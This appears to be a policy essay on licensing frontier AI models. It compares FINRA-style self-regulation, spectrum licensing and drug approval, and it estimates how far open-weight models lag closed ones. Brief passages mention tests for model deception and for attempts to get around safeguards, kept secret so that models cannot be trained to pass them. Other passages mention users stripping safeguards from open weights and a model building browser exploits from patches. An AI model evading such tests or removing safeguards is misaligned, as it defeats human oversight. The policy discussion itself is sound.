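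Rules based on what incumbents already do may be the biggest danger for entrants. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests that national standards build on efforts like Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and draw on industry best practices and guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum. Thomas notes that every major lab except xAI belongs to the Forum. Members would have little to change, while an entrant that controls risks differently might have to reorganize its work to match theirs. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticizes Google more broadly for helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

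Something like this may have happened already. On August 4, 2026, leading AI companies met at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration kept the framework private and that smaller labs objected. If that framework became the basis for a license, the companies at the meeting would have a head start, because other companies can't prepare for a review whose rules they aren't allowed to see.

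### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that competition is pushing AI forward faster than anyone can understand it. He says the United States should therefore create a standards body modeled on FINRA, with federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be substantial to cover first-rate staff and a lot of compute for testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should be a majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

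The body would choose benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as frontier. It would encourage the developers of such models to publish technical details, protect their systems from intruders, vet key employees and pay for safety research. It would test the models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where the tests involved national security. The body would consult AI labs on the first tests, but should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

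At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Only this mandatory stage is a license. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the tests were ready to become mandatory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's readers that the plan needs "a clear and precise roadmap" from the first stage to the second.

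The rules would also cover foreign and open-weight models, but would exempt models behind the frontier, "say from startups or academia". A start-up that grew into a serious rival would lose the exemption, as it would under any high threshold. Hassabis thinks the start-up would welcome the change because being labelled a frontier lab would carry prestige. The start-up might welcome it if customers learned to look for the label.

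A thirty-day delay is a quarter of the four months that GPT-5 spent as OpenAI's flagship. In the earlier worked case, a delay of that proportion was just enough to keep the large entrant out. The actual harm would probably be smaller if competitors also had to wait.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. That could improve safety, because no lab wants to slow down alone. But antitrust law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to release products more slowly, and for good reason. A slowdown that applied to every developer would also roughly preserve the companies' current ranking while it lasted.

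### The other versions, and what became of them

Thomas had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, three months before Hassabis did. Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory organization. Every member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. A lab that broke the rules by releasing a model could be fined, have the model suspended or, in extreme cases, be banned from operating.

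By July, Thomas had changed several of these details. Members would now elect the industry's representatives, which makes it harder for one company to push through rules that favor it, and independent governors would outnumber those representatives by two or three. Elections could be worse for an entrant, which got a seat by joining under the April plan but would now have to win a vote among its competitors. Thomas also wants the government supervisor, rather than the body, to decide which developers must join. Hassabis would let the body set the benchmarks, which gives the incumbents on its board some influence over who needs a license.

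Google's June proposal is more cautious than its own AI chief's. Its frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, would have a board of independent directors and industry representatives, under an agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. Each lab would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor to check once a year whether the lab had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the lab would attest that it had complied. Nobody would have to approve the release, so this isn't a license. But Google expects audits to start assessing safety itself once good standards exist.

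The White House plan came to light on July 17. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. 杨's account of the same report, *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, adds that the regulator would answer to the SEC and that financial and technology companies would help set the standards. Banks buy AI models and fear cyberattacks, so they might be a useful check on the labs. It was still unclear which tests the regulator would run.

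None of these bodies existed by early December 2026, although Hassabis had hoped to have one working before the end of the year. The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization during the summer, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On September 29 President Trump published a voluntary accord instead. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

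Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message to the companies as "police yourselves". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, found enforcement an open question. An entrant needs no one's permission under the accord, but it also gets none of the protections a statute could provide, such as public rules and a right of appeal.

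### Why brokerage firms have been disappearing

FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it was formed in 2007, roughly 3,940 at the end of 2015 and about 3,300 at the end of 2023. FINRA calls a firm small if it has no more than 150 registered brokers, and about nine in ten members have been small throughout, so most of the firms that disappeared were small too. The number of brokers fell much less, from around 670,000 to 630,000, so the average firm grew from about 134 brokers to 190.

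Critics of FINRA blame compliance costs. A firm with ten brokers needs written procedures, a compliance officer and an annual audit, much as a firm with a thousand does. This is the fixed-cost problem again, and it is surely part of the explanation.

Self-regulation can't easily explain the whole fall in FINRA's membership, because it was in place before the fall began. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had about 5,400 members in 1996. The number hardly changed in the decade before FINRA, then fell by a third in the sixteen years after. Over the later period, online trading pushed commissions down, and the largest retail brokers cut them to zero on most stock trades in 2019, so small firms that depended on commissions would have struggled under any regulator.

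Many brokers also became investment advisers, who charge clients a yearly fee and answer directly to the SEC or a state. The number of advisers registered with the SEC rose from roughly 10,500 in 2012 to more than 15,000 in 2023. Some people may have switched to avoid FINRA, which doesn't supervise advisers. Others switched because clients preferred to pay a yearly fee, and the totals don't separate the two groups. Still, the growth in advisers suggests that counting brokerage firms alone exaggerates the loss of competition for investors' money.

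### When the industry body worked against entrants

The critics' best evidence predates FINRA. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market that NASD owned, were avoiding certain prices. Dealers could quote in eighths of a dollar, but they almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks in the study. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which dealers earned, at 25 cents or more. Many of them started using odd eighths soon after newspapers reported the finding.

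The SEC censured NASD in August 1996 for failing to enforce its own rules against the dealers, who had a lot of influence over how it was run. NASD settled without admitting the findings and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

Some small firms had learned to profit from Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders by trading quickly against dealers whose quotes were out of date. The dealers lost money and complained. The SEC also found that NASD had pursued these firms unusually hard and had judged membership applicants by criteria that weren't in its rules. An industry body had used its control over admission against the kind of entrant that was costing its most powerful members money.

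The SEC had supervised NASD for more than half a century by then, yet two outside academics were the ones who exposed the pricing. The settlement required NASD to apply uniform standards to applicants, put more outsiders on its board and protect its regulatory staff from the dealers' commercial interests. It would be sensible for an AI licensing body to adopt these rules from the start rather than after a scandal.

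More recent complaints are mostly that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks its fines are so low that some larger brokerages would rather pay them than spend enough on compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved FINRA's warning label for high-risk brokers, in a year when FINRA applied it to none. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't neutral. A fine that a large company can treat as a routine expense may still ruin a small one, and in that case leniency would weaken safety without helping entrants much.

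Thomas argues that oversight would be easier in AI because there would be perhaps a dozen members, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But Madoff was prominent, having chaired Nasdaq and served on NASD's board. FINRA could fairly answer that the fraud was in his advisory business, which it didn't regulate. Even so, regulators may find it harder to suspect a prominent member than an obscure one, and in frontier AI every member would be prominent.

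### The criticisms and the replies

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts a narrow role for a self-regulatory organization but doesn't want it to replace public regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…* (2026), he worries about "locking in a system that benefits a few incumbent players" and their investors. Supporters reply that an independent board, seats for open-source developers and federal oversight would prevent this.

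A public majority on the board helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, by Thomas's count, but its chairman is the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, according to FINRA (2026). Nguyen and colleagues also describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. Thomas would require majorities of both the industry governors and the independent governors to approve each new independent governor, in order to find people whom both sides respect. This would also give incumbent companies a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain them.

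Open-source seats would add members likely to object to rules that only closed models can satisfy. They would do little for new entrants with closed models, and companies that don't exist yet can't have representatives. FINRA reserves three of its industry seats for small firms, and an AI body could do something similar for developers in their first few years. Thomas, by contrast, would have companies that deploy open models follow the supervisor's rules without taking part in the organization.

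Federal oversight lets a company appeal if it fails the body's tests. But Frazier shows that in the securities industry, oversight kept growing until little self-regulation was left. William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman in the 1930s, wanted the exchanges to lead, with government keeping a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation fell short, and the agency now reviews far more of what self-regulatory bodies do. Oversight of an AI body could grow the same way, leaving an entrant to wait first for the body's decision and then for the agency's.

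The courts may require close oversight in any case. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls a similar argument for abolishing such bodies, but defends the model for AI on the grounds that ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow. The *Alpine* ruling protects firms already in business, so an entrant whose first model failed the tests would still be off the market while it appealed.

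Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work among separate groups instead of relying on the board. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This seems to protect entrants better than adding a few independent governors would, because incumbents couldn't fund the writing of rules that their challengers must meet. The system would still depend on the companies' knowledge, since they would lend engineers to build the tools.

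Thomas's main answer to the entrenchment claim is that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in compute, so compliance costs are "not a meaningful moat". He is probably right about fees and paperwork. But in the worked cases, delay and the risk of refusal cost the large entrant far more, and a board friendly to incumbents could increase these costs most easily. Thomas also expects potential entrants and their investors to object to unfair rules during public comment, but the investors may be less willing to object because they also have money in the incumbents.

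### Whether lobbying by incumbents shows that a rule is bad

Incumbents' support for a rule is weak evidence against it. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that bootleggers and Baptists both favored laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. A legislator who knows that the bootleggers approve can infer who will profit from the law, but not whether Sunday drinking does harm.

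The largest company in an industry sometimes supports a good rule out of self-interest. DuPont, then the leading maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, supported international limits on them in 1986, a year before governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. It was well placed to sell the substitutes. The ozone layer is now recovering, and rejecting the treaty because DuPont stood to gain would have been a mistake.

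Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They would ask anyone alleging it to show what the public interest required, that the policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately acted to cause that move. Evidence of lobbying helps only with the third point. The first two require comparing the rule with what safety would need if no incumbent had asked for anything.

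Much of Google's plan passes that comparison. Anyone worried about biological weapons would want tests for them, and many independent researchers also want to replace the compute threshold with a measure of dangerous capabilities. The confidentiality rule does worse, since Google would have auditors send all final reports to the FARO in confidence, after the company has had a chance to address the findings. It makes sense to hide the details of a security hole, but not the overall result. If customers can't see that an incumbent barely passed, they will go by reputation, which an entrant doesn't have.

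Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the Hassabis plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. All three run companies that compete with Google, and their support could reflect a shared fear of the technology or a shared interest in keeping others out. But Kahn also names Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box, whose companies mostly buy AI models and would pay more if licensing reduced competition. Their support is some evidence that the plan appeals to more than companies seeking to keep out competitors, though the essay they endorsed left open who would set the threshold, how the body would treat a new applicant and what would happen if it missed its own deadline.

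## Why spectrum is licensed, and whether downloadable models can be

Open-weight models are much harder to supervise than banks or brokerages, which can't easily operate in secret because their customers have to find them. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and no regulator can get the copies back. Some critics conclude that licensing suits only scarce resources, and their usual example is spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that broadcasters and phone companies use.

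### How radio came to need licenses

A radio receiver picks out a station by its frequency. If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, the receiver gets both signals, and listeners may not be able to make out either. Engineers call this interference. Spectrum never gets used up, since another station can use a frequency once the first goes off the air, but two stations can't share a frequency in the same place at the same time.

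American radio stations have needed a license since 1912. The Secretary of Commerce issued them at first, but courts ruled in two 1920s cases that the secretary could neither refuse an applicant nor hold a station to its assigned frequency. That made the license little more than registration. After the second ruling, in 1926, almost 200 new stations went on the air in about seven months, using whatever frequencies they liked. Congress created a commission with the power to refuse licenses in 1927, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced it in 1934.

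A broadcast license specifies a frequency, a place and a maximum power. It protects the holder's signal by keeping everyone else off the frequency. Licensing therefore rations channels, since giving a Chicago channel to one applicant means refusing it to the others.

### Auctions and unlicensed bands

The economist Ronald Coase criticized this system in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. Coase pointed out that land and steel are also scarce, but buyers bid for them instead of applying to a commission. He blamed the chaos of the 1920s on the fact that nobody owned the right to a frequency. He argued that the government could define rights that didn't overlap, sell them and let the owners resell them, though when he presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner began by asking whether it was a joke. Coase also objected that giving away licenses worth up to millions encouraged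 applicants to use political influence.

The FCC continued to choose license holders through hearings, and in the 1980s it used lotteries for many cellular licenses, which drew nearly 400,000 applications. One group of investors won the license for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a phone company for $41 million. Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and they have since raised more than $200 billion.

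Auctions stop the government from giving away valuable licenses, but they favor companies with money. Verizon and AT&T placed about 85 percent of the $81 billion in winning bids in a 2021 auction of spectrum for 5G phones. In 1996, the FCC had tried to help entrants by reserving some licenses for smaller companies and letting them pay in installments. A start-up called NextWave bid $4.7 billion and went bankrupt before it had built a network. The FCC tried to cancel the licenses, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law prohibited this, and NextWave sold many of them to large phone companies.

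Some frequencies need no rationing. In 1985 the FCC opened several bands, including one that microwave ovens interfere with, to a new class of low-power devices that people can use without a license. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth developed in those bands. Neighbors can run their routers on the same band because the signals are weak and the devices take turns or change channels.

Wi-Fi is "unlicensed" only in the sense that its users don't need a license. Manufacturers must still get a router's design certified before they can sell it, which makes the certificate a license for the product. Most supporters of AI licensing want something closer to this than to a broadcast license, because the FCC can approve any number of router designs.

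### Wheeler's objection

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, responded to Altman's request for an agency that would license the most capable models. He argued that spectrum is scarce, whereas anyone can download open-source models for free and a growing community keeps improving them.

Wheeler also knew how hard it is to enforce a licensing requirement when the activity is cheap. The FCC shut down one pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop connected to an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expected "pirate AI" likewise to be less powerful than the licensed models but still very useful.

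Wheeler thinks licensing went badly even for spectrum. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses, and Wheeler calls them a blunt instrument that came to protect their holders' business interests. Broadcasters were supposed to provide a diversity of voices, competition and fairness in return for their licenses, but the industry got those obligations weakened or removed. Wheeler says the licensing he saw was anti-competitive "because only the chosen could participate", and that it enriched incumbents by creating near-monopolies.

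Some of that harm came from rationing, because the FCC can't give every applicant a channel. An AI authority could license every developer that passed its tests, so near-monopolies would follow only if the tests were so expensive or slow that few companies could pass. Wheeler's point about politics applies much better to AI, because any company with a valuable license has the money and the motive to defend it.

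The pirate radio comparison understates the enforcement problem. The FCC finds pirate stations by tracing their transmissions with direction-finding equipment mounted in vehicles, but a model running on a private server emits no signal that an inspector could trace. Open models have also become much stronger since 2024, so "pirate AI" could be more capable than a weak model on a laptop.

Wheeler did want AI to be regulated. He called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because it included standards and an agency to enforce them. He wanted both to apply to everyone who offers AI, and he objected to giving a few large developers what he called a golden ticket.

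### Drugs and aircraft are not scarce either

Most licenses exist for reasons other than scarcity, contrary to what the scarcity objection assumes. Licensing for drugs, aircraft and banks, for example, doesn't depend on a limit to how many people can use the resource at once. A rival can copy a drug's formula once it is public, but nobody can sell the drug without approval. Regulators certify each aircraft design because passengers can't check its safety themselves. Banks need charters largely because their failures hurt depositors.

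Coase's criticism also weakens the assumption, because even in radio, scarcity alone didn't require officials to choose who used the spectrum. So scarcity is neither a necessary nor a sufficient reason for a license.

Licensing for safety can also leave room for many suppliers. About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generic drugs, whose makers need their own approvals. Since 1984, generic makers have been able to rely on the original maker's evidence of safety instead of repeating the trials. Generic drugs are competitive because drugs are easy to copy, and critics cite the same ease of copying as a reason not to license AI.

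The objection does rule out capping the number of frontier developers, auctioning a fixed number of licenses or giving one company exclusive rights to a field. One developer's model doesn't stop another's from working, so these limits would create scarcity instead of managing it.

But copying can make a license hard to enforce. Making an unapproved drug takes ingredients and equipment for every batch, whereas anyone who wants an unapproved model only has to download it. Safety can still be a reason to license models even though they aren't scarce, but a license does little for safety if the authority can't enforce it.

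### Falling costs and visible data centers

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would be hard to enforce in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2023. Malicious developers can ignore the law, so the government would have to find them, presumably by making data centers report customers who use a lot of computing power. That might work while training is expensive, but as it gets cheaper, the government would have to watch smaller and smaller users in more and more countries.

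They noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Their language-model example was Falcon, then among the most capable open models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. They put its cost at under $1 million. The rental prices they quote imply about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though bulk buyers pay less. They concluded that a license would gain "a few years" at most for any given level of capability.

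A 44-fold drop in seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of training a given model would take almost 13 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million. At the newer estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain each year, discussed earlier, it would take less than four.

Supporters can reply that the authority doesn't need to find everyone. The newest models still need enormous numbers of chips, which come from very few suppliers and sit in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Most of these chips are also within reach of American law. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Amodei makes a related argument for export controls, which is that China can't build more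 powerful models than the United States without American chips.

This seems right about the first model to reach a new level of capability, but it is much less convincing about the models that follow. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, which Amodei says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Further training of a published model takes far less computing power still, and copying it takes almost none. A license could therefore control who reaches the frontier first, at least within one country, but it would not stop others from following. The value of that control depends on how soon they do.

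### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching scores. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had come out.

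Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones from the length of the tasks each can complete. Closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, and task length doubles every 5.5 months, which implies a lag of 4.4 months. Epoch AI averages the gap on its general capabilities index. Two other estimates cover only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, compares results on 17 benchmarks.

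| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
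| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows probably explain much of the disagreement. Developers can practice for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but not for questions they have never seen. The ranking of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also depends heavily on the test. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws on a benchmark called CyberGym, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But on Epoch AI's broader hacking index it scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the leaders scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores on that index come from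 only a few tests.

The lag also varies by ability. An open-weight model can be three months behind overall but further behind at hacking or understanding pictures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A licensing authority should care most about the lag in dangerous abilities, which so far seems to be longer than the overall lag.

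These comparisons leave out closed models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best model in existence. The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so an estimate made just after such a release gives a shorter lag than one made just before.

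It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. On AISI's tests, it fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag had "broadly held", with an open-weight model from November matching a closed one from June. Mozilla's figures show open models' task length doubling every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But in Raschka's figures for major releases since 2024, the lag fluctuates between about two and six months, so there is little trend to extrapolate.

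### What a few months would buy

Suppose a license makes closed developers put strong safeguards on a model that is good at hacking. If an open-weight model with the same ability comes out five months later, attackers can use that one and remove its safeguards. The license has then delayed attackers by five months, and the next generation of closed models gives defenders another temporary head start.

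That window could be quite valuable for defending against hacking. AISI calls it preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. But the repairs have to reach users. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders who take months to install updates would lose most of the time gained from a license.

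A few months would help much less against a biological attack. Amodei thinks a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, and that a defense would take years even in the best case. A license that covered only closed models would barely reduce that risk. The dangerous ability would still become public long before a vaccine was ready, unless every country able to produce open-weight models required a similar check before their release.

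The licensed companies would lose about a third of a 93-day lead if closed models had to wait 30 days for a review, as under Hassabis' plan, and open-weight models didn't. The loss might be smaller, because developers that distill closed models would have to wait for those models too. A new closed developer would also face a free competitor sooner, and would have no older model to sell during the review.

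### Exempting open-weight models

The simplest approach is to leave open-weight models out. The Trump administration did this in the voluntary review framework it presented to AI companies in August 2026, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models.

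An exemption preserves a lot of competition. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. Open-weight models can be very cheap. On one of AISI's simulated attacks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A company that can switch to an open-weight model has some protection against price increases by the incumbents.

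Open models don't replace closed ones everywhere. In Mozilla's survey, half of developers used both kinds, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of tools for running open models rather than weaknesses in the models themselves. Mozilla makes open-source software and campaigns for open AI, so it has a stake in that explanation.

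The exemption would encourage developers to publish weights to avoid the license, even though a published model is the one kind that nobody can withdraw. A developer that expected the authority to refuse a closed model could release the weights instead, so the law would have led to a more dangerous outcome.

The exemption also wouldn't help every entrant equally. A start-up that gives its model away needs some other way to recover the cost. Nvidia can give away a model and sell more chips, and Amazon can rent out the computers that run it. The exemption might therefore bring in more large companies from neighboring markets than start-ups.

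### Licensing the release

A legislature could instead require developers to get permission before publishing the weights of a model above some level of capability. An authority can do little after release. As AISI explains, the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or repair the safeguards, and users can remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also discussed irreversible release in a November 2026 report.

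Anthropic's position is roughly that of Amodei, who opposes banning open-weight models but wants mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He would use the tests to find out whether open weights add to the danger, rather than assume an answer. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The same test could pass a closed model and fail an open-weight model with identical abilities. A closed model with a dangerous ability can pass if its safeguards work, but for an open-weight model a sensible examiner would ignore any safeguard that a user can remove. If most frontier models have dangerous abilities, a testing requirement could stop nearly all open-weight releases at the frontier, even without an explicit ban. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open-weight models safer, in which case more of them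 could pass.

The authority would also have reason to be cautious about open-weight models, because it can withdraw a mistaken approval of a closed model but can refuse an open-weight model only before its release. A careful official would therefore want more evidence and more time, and both make entry less attractive.

Some developers already release models in stages, which suggests a way to make waiting for a license easier on them. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Axios reported that Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. A law could similarly let a developer sell access to a model as soon as it met the conditions for closed models, while the authority took longer to review the release of the weights. The developer would have some income during the second review, but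 companies that mainly wanted to download the model would still have to wait.

A national release license also cannot keep attackers from using models released abroad. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure, on December 1, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for almost four weeks and scored higher, 337 against 323. Refusing Ergo a license would have deprived American customers of a domestic alternative, while attackers could still have used the stronger Kimi model. A refusal would make more sense if Ergo were unusually good at something dangerous, or if it were ahead of every foreign model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

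### Licensing hosts and large computing sites

The authority could license the companies that run large models for others, rather than the weights. A host can watch for customers who seem to be planning attacks, add filters and cut off users, which restores some of the control that the developer gave up. Hosts are also much easier to find than downloaded copies because they have buildings and bank accounts.

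How much a license for large sites would cover depends on the hardware a dangerous model needs. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leading model on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. The most capable models would mostly run at sites that an authority could identify, but an attacker willing to accept a somewhat weaker model could buy a server to run it. The license would do more to prevent attacks that need thousands of copies of a model running at once.

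Hosting licenses would create a barrier to entry in a different market, the one for hosting models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could meet almost any requirement, and they also sell or invest in AI models. Smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks compete largely by running open-weight models cheaply, and a high fixed cost for a license could push their customers toward the three large clouds. A licensed host that also developed models could then influence which of its competitors' models were easy to use.

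Customers who run models on their own machines complicate licensing further. A hospital may keep a model in its own data center so that patient records never leave the building. If the rule covered that site, the hospital might need a license just to use software it had downloaded. Exempting organizations that run models only for themselves would protect the hospital, but it would also exempt a criminal group with its own servers. The rule would therefore have to rely mainly on the size threshold, as it does for developers.

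### Restricting foreign models

The United States came close to another approach in July 2026, after Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot AI model, nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. The administration considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese developers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to a New York Times account that The Decoder (2026) summarizes. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described a slower campaign of procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American users.

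Technology companies objected in a public letter on July 24. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signers. By August 3 the letter had more than 270, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which had not signed the first version (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The signers said that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud providers and chip makers, and keep customers from being locked in to a single provider. They acknowledged that nobody can control the weights after release, but argued that defenders need access to capable models too.

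Most of the signers had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, cloud companies rent out computers, and firms like DoorDash and Uber want cheap AI. Self-interest is a harder explanation for OpenAI and Google, since restricting Chinese models would remove some of their cheapest competition. But they also publish some open-weight models, and they gave up very little by signing, so their support is only modest evidence that they weren't trying to keep competitors out.

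Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Amodei wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He also thought a ban would do little for safety, because the people most likely to misuse a model aren't legitimate American businesses. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted the government to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. The signers defended distillation as a normal technique and asked for narrow rules against unlawful uses. The rules on distillation matter to entrants everywhere, because training on a stronger model's outputs is one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

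After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, The Decoder reports. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees raised the issue again, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

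Both sides of this debate worry about lock-in. The letter's signers fear that a closed provider could raise prices or withdraw a model, and the House chairs warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. Both can happen, but a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them even if the developer disappears. This gives it more bargaining power than a customer of a closed service has, although it still depends on the developer for better versions.

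At present, a general ban would hurt competition more than the other three treatments. American buyers who wanted open weights would have to use models about six months behind the frontier rather than three, and some would go to the closed incumbents instead. American open-weight developers would gain customers, which might help them catch up. Under the chairs' narrower restriction, private buyers could still choose Chinese models outside sensitive infrastructure and federal work, though a company with some federal contracts might find it easier to drop those models altogether than to keep two systems separate.

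## Approval before release in China, India and the United States

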